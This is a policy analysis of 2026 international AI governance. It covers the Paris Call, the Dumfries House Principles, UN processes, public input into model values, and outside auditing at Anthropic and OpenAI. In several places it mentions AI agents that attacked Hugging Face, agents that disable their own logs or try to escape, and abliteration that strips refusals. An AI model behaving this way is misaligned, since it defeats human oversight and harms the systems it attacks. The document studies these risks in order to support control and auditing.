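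The demand on companies is the closest to existing practice, since Anthropic and OpenAI already test their models before release and let some outsiders examine them. Making the tests mandatory would be new, and it would take a law, because a company can drop a test it imposes on itself whenever it likes. Some of the signatories could pass one. Australia announced its plan for binding rules seven weeks later, and von der Leyen's Commission can already enforce the AI Act.

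Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency inspects nuclear sites, whereas the leaders propose only that states explore a body able to "enable verification". They don't say what the thresholds would be or what states would do after meeting. Governments would have to negotiate all of this, and the companies' trouble defining their own thresholds suggests it would take a long time.

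Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that the companies can carry on as before during years of treaty talks. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

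Spielkamp is right that enforcement can start without a new institution. But hacking laws may be less useful than he hopes, because they usually require intent, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that an executive intended a break-in that the company's own staff noticed only days later.

### Who signed the Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 politicians, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the only one of the five texts that governments and companies signed together.

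Official lists of who signed the Paris Declaration differ. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Canadian prime minister's list, as reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four nonprofit groups.

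The Dutch list may include governments that only attended. Its nine governments are those of France and the eight countries whose leaders took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). But Global News also counts Japan among the countries that endorsed the declaration, which remains open to new signatories. Six governments and nine companies appear on both lists.

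*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

### Common standards and a public repository

The Paris Call commits policymakers, researchers and developers to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would cover misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as well as misalignment and loss of control. Common technical standards and test methods would support it and have to keep pace with the models. The signatories expect the international network of AI safety institutes to help make results comparable.

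The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository "could" hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. This would improve on current system cards, for which each company chooses its own tests and format. But the text doesn't set a date for the repository or name anyone to run it. It also doesn't define "sensitive", so a company could withhold its most worrying results.

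Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", under those authorities' oversight. This is the most promising sentence in the text because it ties the companies to rules that somebody else approves and so gives them what Bovens calls a forum. Its effect depends on which standards the authority has approved. The European Commission has accepted a code of practice that covers loss of control, while the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, relies on the voluntary White House Accord. The declaration also doesn't specify which country's authority counts when a company builds a model in one country and sells it in another.

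A national authority might not be a neutral judge, either. Global News reports that Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before both signed the Paris Call. A government with that much money in a developer has a reason to judge it leniently.

### Evaluation, shutdown and early warning

Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their commitment to independent evaluation is much weaker, because they will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under the second condition, a company that gives outside evaluators no access could claim to be following its existing practice.

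The shutdown commitment has fewer qualifications. Developers must have mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". That wording is apparently a response to the summer of 2026, when agents that were still being tested attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI already has such a control, but smaller signatories may have to do a good deal of work to comply. The commitment doesn't cover copies that users have made of a model with public weights, because the developer can't shut those down. The signatories acknowledge the risk from abliteration, a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they promise no particular measure against it.

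The text also sets no condition for using the off switch. Suppose a signatory finds that its agent switches off its logs in 50 of 1,000 runs. The signatory would have to disclose this known risk and have a way to stop the agent. But it wouldn't have to stop the agent or delay its release unless an authority had set a standard that the agent failed. The Seoul commitments at least required each company to set its own limit.

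The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information and running alert systems for early warning. On the details, they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information on serious ones. They also mention "precursor signals", which would include near misses such as an agent that tried to escape and failed. Sharing those would go beyond what most companies do now and help others prevent the same failure. But the text sets no deadline and doesn't say who should receive a warning. The signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

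Many governments aren't equipped to receive such warnings. Zeng and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Governments make one fairly definite promise, to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. In the declaration, they only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify liability for large-scale harm, although ABC Color's account of the French communiqué says policymakers committed to clarifying it.

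### Is the Paris Call enforceable?

The French communiqué contains neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and that the signatories have not agreed on shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

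His criticism fits the record of the 2023 White House commitments, which also had no official check. The Paris Call could do a little better if the repository appears, because outsiders could then see who had contributed. A company that published nothing would face some embarrassment, though that is a weak penalty.

Most of the Paris Call describes things that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI already do or have promised elsewhere. The standard format and the sharing of near misses would be new for them. Cohere, which has a much weaker framework, would have more to change.

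### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III presented a set of ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. The principles began at a meeting he called in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the participants then worked on the text in confidential discussions run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people took part. Google, Nvidia and Amazon are not on either list of Paris Call signatories.

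The principles are so general that a developer could agree with all of them without changing a single test. According to them, AI is an essential engine of human progress, prudence at the frontier is common sense, and power must not go unchecked. Under these principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. It should serve people and the environment, share its benefits and burdens fairly, and widen access to good work and education. People must remain responsible when the stakes are highest.

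The principles are meant to frame values and limits for judging choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system, according to Ditchley's explanation in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised them for looking beyond regulation. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, thinks engineers must now put them into practice, including by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

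Two passages are more specific. One, quoted by The National, states that AI developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The other, according to Infobae, states that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement, and that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards must answer for it.

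Campaigners had asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. The Dumfries text names three plausible ones but leaves governments to set them. People from the largest companies helped write this passage, which is still useful because those companies will find it harder to claim later that voluntary policies are enough for the worst dangers. Stuart Russell, who welcomed the principles, told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show why companies can't go on deciding alone.

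### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has two standing processes on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments, companies and researchers a place to discuss it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that both grew out of a report by an advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres. The panel released its preliminary report at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

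Neither can impose a rule on a company, but the panel can work quickly. It published a brief on AI agents and loss of human control on 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Guterres welcomed the Call for Control the same day, asked member states to explore the proposed institution, and invited frontier companies and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A panel that depends on companies for information will have some of the European Commission's difficulties, and this one has no legal power to demand answers.

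Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Council can bind every member state in a way no other UN body can, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

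Interest in AI is growing at the UN. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Governments find it much harder to agree. On 25 November the Assembly's economic committee, the Second Committee, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so only 43% of the 183 countries that took part voted for it. The draft, introduced by Russia, would confirm the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can help development. It also addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue.

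EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises the objections. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft didn't duplicate anything.

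The vote is therefore poor evidence about who wants global standards for frontier AI. Norway voted against the draft two months after helping launch the Call for Control, and the draft would not have created the institution that Norway wants. But if countries divide this sharply over a text about discussion and development, one that let inspectors into AI companies would be much harder to pass.

### The United States and China

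The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, along with 26 other governments and the EU, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was among 61 countries that supported "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States refused. Vice-President J.D. Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. Neither country signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call.

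President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the General Assembly (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was more precise at the Security Council, where he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position allows talks, and Bessent did go to Macron's meeting, but it apparently rules out an institution with power over American companies.

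The administration prefers to deal with China directly. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Center on International Cooperation describes the agreement on incidents as narrow. It could still matter a great deal, because a government that sees an AI agent attacking its networks needs to know quickly whether another state sent it. But the channel is for use after something has gone wrong, and it sets no standard for the model involved.

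In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. The Chinese government presented it as a way to help developing countries benefit from AI and to coordinate national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Its remit would be much broader than that of the institution in the Call for Control, which would focus on frontier models and verification. Governments that want help building an AI industry may find China's proposal more attractive, but it would do little to establish whether a given model is safe.

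Chinese and Western experts seem closer on the technical questions than their governments are. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report by Zeng and colleagues, which recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to shut systems down. Western companies' frameworks contain much the same ideas. However, the report doesn't represent the position of any government or company, and letting a rival check thresholds is harder to agree on than having them.

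### The EU and developing countries

The EU already has a binding law, so it needs a new declaration less than most governments do. Von der Leyen signed the Call for Control, and three member states, Finland, France and the Netherlands, appear on both lists for the Paris Call. ABC Color names no EU institution among the participants, which is odd for a meeting about common rules. The EU opposed the Russian draft over how the UN should proceed, which doesn't show that it opposes global standards.

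Developing countries don't have a single position either. Cuba argued in the Second Committee that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting its rules. Mexico voted for the draft but wanted the committee to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for the poorest countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

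Zambia's complaint applies beyond that one vote, because a country with an equal vote may still be unable to pay for experts to read drafts, run tests or attend meetings. Kenya's institute graded answers in the joint tests but did not choose what to measure. Kenya signed the Call for Control, which demands scientific capacity in every region, and that would help. Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a capacity-building network in July, but he is about to leave office, and much will depend on whether his successor can find donors.

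### Britain's year as G20 president

In February 2025 the United Kingdom joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement, citing concerns about national security and "global governance", according to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). But Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. He hopes leaders will ratify it at their Manchester summit in November 2027, the Associated Press reports.

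The government has also spoken of a separate plan, a regulatory "coalition of the willing". The G20 works by consensus, so any agreement there would have to satisfy Trump, and he may accept nothing stronger than the White House Accord. A coalition could adopt stricter rules without him. It would have no authority over how American companies train their models, but it could require the same evidence from any company that wants to sell in its members' markets, as the EU has begun to do.

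## Whose values would a common standard carry?

A coalition of governments that asks every company for the same evidence must first decide what that evidence should show. This is fairly easy for biological weapons, because almost nobody wants a model to help make them. It is harder when a user asks for a campaign speech, a history of a protest that the local government has banned, or erotica. Engineers can measure how often a model refuses such requests, but they have no special expertise in deciding how often it should.

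### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel bases his case for fair principles on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality because evidence and argument can't settle it. Building a moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on everyone who rejects it, even if it were true. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles.

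One way to choose values for a common standard is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are the obvious candidate, since some people support them because they think life is sacred and others because rights promote welfare. But the rights with the widest support are rights not to be harmed, and these give little guidance on most of what a chatbot does. Rights to goods such as health care would give developers more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

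AI ethics codes also tend to name the same principles. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but the meaning of these words varied between documents. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and Latin America were poorly represented.

Another way to choose the values is to ask what rules people would pick from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects them to want AI that is safe and leaves room for human control. They might also insist that it benefit the world's poorest people. But nobody can stand behind the veil, so somebody has to guess what people there would pick, and a company may well guess that they would pick its existing policy.

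The remaining option is to combine people's actual views by voting or discussion. This can make principles legitimate as well as sensible, because people have endorsed them. But majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three people rank a chatbot's possible replies to a question about picking locks:

- Ann prefers an answer, then an answer with a warning, then a refusal.
- Ben prefers the warning, then a refusal, then a plain answer.
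- Cleo prefers a refusal, then a plain answer, then the warning, which she thinks is useless.

Suppose that in a group of three people, two prefer a plain answer to a warning, two prefer a warning to a refusal, and two prefer a refusal to a plain answer. Whichever reply the group picks, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel points out that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind, but he thinks public debate can still help people choose among imperfect proposals.

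### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, tried the voting approach. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

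The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. An AI agent with access to email could do it today, so removing that statement now would be a decision about values rather than technical limits.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

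score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. If everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement but only 70% of the smaller group did, it would score 0.70 and fail, although about 89% of all participants would have supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection because a large minority can block a statement, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered for the software to recognise as a group. The cut-off also had no democratic basis, since the researchers chose it to get 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

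Researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well in maths and language, but the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer.

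The paper's abstract describes the models as equally harmless, but in the detailed results, the model based on Anthropic's principles has a barely significant advantage of 22 Elo points. With a gap that size, raters would prefer it about 53% of the time, so the public's version was only slightly less safe, at least on this measure.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can write principles that a developer can use. It is weaker evidence that the model followed them, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and many of the hardest choices about values arise in those conflicts.

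### OpenAI's grants and survey

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that applicants had to address policy questions from a list they were given. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024).

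The teams had some success finding agreement. One produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But in every session that team also found a small group who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI answering certain questions, and majority voting overrode them. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, which would bias a survey towards permissive rules.

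OpenAI then set up a team to bring public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's behaviour specification, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

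That figure is less reassuring than it seems. If it counts how often two rankings put a pair of answers in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

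OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content for a broad audience on any subject, including a particular politician or party, unless it exploits the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. This mostly clarifies the old rule. Many participants also wanted political messages tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass manipulation. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

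OpenAI had a good reason to reject the tailored messages, because participants judged single answers and had no cause to consider how millions of such messages might affect an election. But OpenAI's managers made that judgement alone, while also weighing the company's product plans, and they didn't show participants the final proposals. OpenAI also says it is less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

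| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Who could ignore the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, after researchers wrote 21 sample statements and set the rules for removing others | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's grants | The ten teams, within OpenAI's programme on model behaviour | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | OpenAI |

According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, principles are legitimate only if people already have a recognised right to speak on these matters and influence them. Participants in these exercises had no such right, since companies invited them and could have chosen not to. A common standard could give people this right by requiring companies to consult participants chosen by someone outside the company, let them propose questions, and publish a reason for rejecting any of their recommendations.

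### What China and the United States require

The public can also influence AI through its government, but governments disagree. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". They ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities can suspend a provider that refuses to correct violations and can take technical measures against foreign services.

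China has also written these duties into a test. The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), took effect in November 2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a provider must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and test the model on 300 of them. The model must refuse at least 95%. It must also refuse no more than 5% of 300 legitimate questions, so a model that refuses everything would fail. Few Western rules for frontier models have a pass mark this precise. A political requirement can evidently be as testable as a technical one, once a government has settled what the model may say.

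In the United States, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, a real failure of accuracy. But the order itself is hard to describe as neutral, because it singles out one side's ideas as dogma. The only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it places the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. At the signing, President Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

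The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules. It applies only to government purchases, and a company can meet its duty to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as its behaviour specification. Guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to request basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can cancel the contract of a vendor that won't correct a violation. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

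If a user asks for an accurate history of a protest movement that the Chinese government considers subversive, the American order would require a truthful answer, while the Chinese rules might require a refusal. A company can avoid the contradiction by selling different versions, because the Chinese rules cover only services to the public in mainland China. But OMB guidance lets American agencies ask what a developer changed to comply with another government's regulations, so a company that adapted its model for China or the EU might have to explain this to them. The guidance doesn't forbid such changes, but companies that want federal contracts may hesitate to make them.

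The Chinese and American texts both require accuracy and are against racial discrimination. Their governments could therefore sign an international standard that required AI to be "truthful and non-discriminatory" and then enforce opposite answers to the same question. They could also read "safety" differently, because the Chinese word *ānquán* can mean either safety or security, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of the Chinese standard.

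### A short list of prohibitions

Governments could avoid most of these disputes with a thin standard that covers only what nearly everyone wants to forbid, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical systems, and agents that disable their own monitoring. China and the United States can both want an agent to leave its logs on, even if they disagree about the history of a protest. A thin standard also fits Gabriel's finding that rights not to be harmed have the broadest support.

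But a thin standard would let companies and national governments decide how AI behaves in nearly all its ordinary uses. A chatbot could flatter its users, slant its political answers and hide its sponsor's interests while still meeting a standard against helping people build weapons. People who object to companies choosing these values would gain very little.

Governments can also stretch a prohibition beyond its original purpose. Almost every government would agree to ban support for terrorism, but the Chinese measures list terrorism alongside subversion and harm to the nation's image, and a government can call its peaceful opponents terrorists. The drafters could reduce this danger by describing specific acts, such as giving instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, and avoiding words like "extremism", whose meaning depends on who is judging.

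### Publishing the rules and proving adherence

A procedural standard would let each company choose its model's values but require it to publish them and show that the model follows them. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to criticise its approach. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* adds that a published text lets outsiders tell whether a bad answer was intended or a mistake. The standard could also make companies disclose rules that a government asked them to add, so users would know why a model refused to discuss something.

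A standard that only required companies to publish their values and follow them would allow terrible values. A chatbot built to deny a massacre would pass if its specification called for the denial. Publication helps only where people can object or switch to a competitor, so it helps least in the countries with the worst censorship.

It is also hard to prove that a model follows a standard. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet investigated how far models follow specific principles in their constitutions. In its survey, OpenAI found that different models could interpret the same passage of its Spec differently, so an auditor's choice of interpretation could decide who passed. For now, it would be more realistic for a company to publish its test cases, its failure rate on each rule and the interpretation it used than to claim it had proved that its model obeys the whole document.

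### Agreed values

A substantive standard would go further and specify how models should treat contested subjects, perhaps by requiring balance on political questions or respect for a list of human rights. Only this option would give the public common protection in ordinary use.

Agreement may be easier to reach than it seems from political arguments. Huang and colleagues measured how divided participants were on each statement, and the median result corresponds to a 75-percentage-point gap between agreement and disagreement, such as 85% for and 10% against. But all the participants were American, and many statements were very general. People who agree that a chatbot should be "unbiased and objective" may disagree completely about which answers fit that description.

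Someone would have to interpret these values, and no government is trusted worldwide. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 89% of people in India trusted their own government to regulate AI, compared with 44% in the United States. Across the countries surveyed, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI and 37% trusted the United States. Official values can also change quickly. The American guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and a new president could replace the order.

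The most serious danger is censorship. If a standard gave governments authority over what models say, they could influence what hundreds of millions of people read without banning a book or closing a newspaper. The Chinese pass marks show that this is already practical. Defenders of a substantive standard can reply that companies also restrict speech, and that public rules are at least made by public officials. This is a fair point in a country where voters can remove those officials and courts can strike down the rules, but elsewhere public rule-making offers little protection. Gabriel argues that governing a territory doesn't confer the right to decide how AI is used there. A substantive standard would therefore need limits on what governments could require, such as a ban on making models deny well-established facts, but the governments that most need such limits are the least likely to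 accept them.

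## How could a common standard be checked and enforced?

Any common standard needs someone to check whether companies comply and a penalty for those that don't. To check the rule about agents and their logs, an auditor needs access to the agent and to records of its past work, has to find evidence in them, and must be independent enough to report a failure. The verdict then has to reach people outside the company, including someone with the power to penalize it.

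Suppose, purely for illustration, that an auditor has an 80% chance of getting the right records, a 50% chance of spotting a violation in them and a 75% chance of reporting it publicly, and that an authority acts on half of such reports. A violation would then have a 15% chance of being penalized (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5). Perfect access would raise that to about 19%, while an authority that acted on every report would raise it to 30%. Companies and evaluators made most of their progress in 2026 on access.

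An auditor also needs criteria more exact than the text of most standards. For the rule about logs, the criteria would specify which logs count, how many days of records to sample, and whether a two-second gap is a violation. The Appia Foundation is one of the organizations working to turn AI standards into such criteria. Shared criteria would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, though auditors might then overlook anything the criteria leave out.

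### What an auditor can see

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but companies sometimes give evaluators more access. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw chain of thought and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text before publication.

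METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, which no customer could have tested. For a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR also used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Evaluators need time as well as access. The three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. An auditor with that much material and only six days could easily miss an important log entry.

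| Access | What an auditor could learn about the logs | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the released agent switches off logs in a test | Internal models and the company's own records |
| Special interface | The same, with the agent's reasoning visible and fewer safeguards in the way | What happened during training |
| Internal models and documents | Whether unreleased agents do it, and what staff wrote about it | Anything the company chose not to provide |
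| On-site work with a fixed scope | What happened in one incident or training run | Problems outside the agreed scope |
| Employee-level access | What a member of the safety team could find out | Whatever the agreement excludes |

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei promised employee-level access in September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

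Anthropic's staff can otherwise talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Only METR has these terms so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish.

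Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound slightly stronger than it is, because METR is at the company by invitation and, unlike bank examiners, can be asked to leave.

Two reports that METR published on 5 November show what evaluators can learn from deep access, although the work began before the embedded programme and Anthropic treats it as separate. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk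 from its July models was low, but judges that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had been harsher in May, when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions (METR, 2026). So an evaluator can criticise a company that it depends on for access, but neither verdict obliged Anthropic to act.

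Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make the work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

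That is a serious reason, because a race could make the risk worse. But McCandlish is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves the risk reports that METR reviews, so he has an interest in the answer. A government agency could read the full text under a duty of secrecy and say whether the redactions were fair. This would protect the roadmap, and the company would not be the only judge of what the public can know.

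### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took a different approach. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside groups, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
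- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This work is valuable and covers models in training and internal use, but it doesn't give assessors employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees they may talk to. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under these rules, an engineer who knew that colleagues were ignoring alarms about disabled logs might well keep quiet.

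According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what approved OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This is a good safeguard because it at least lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

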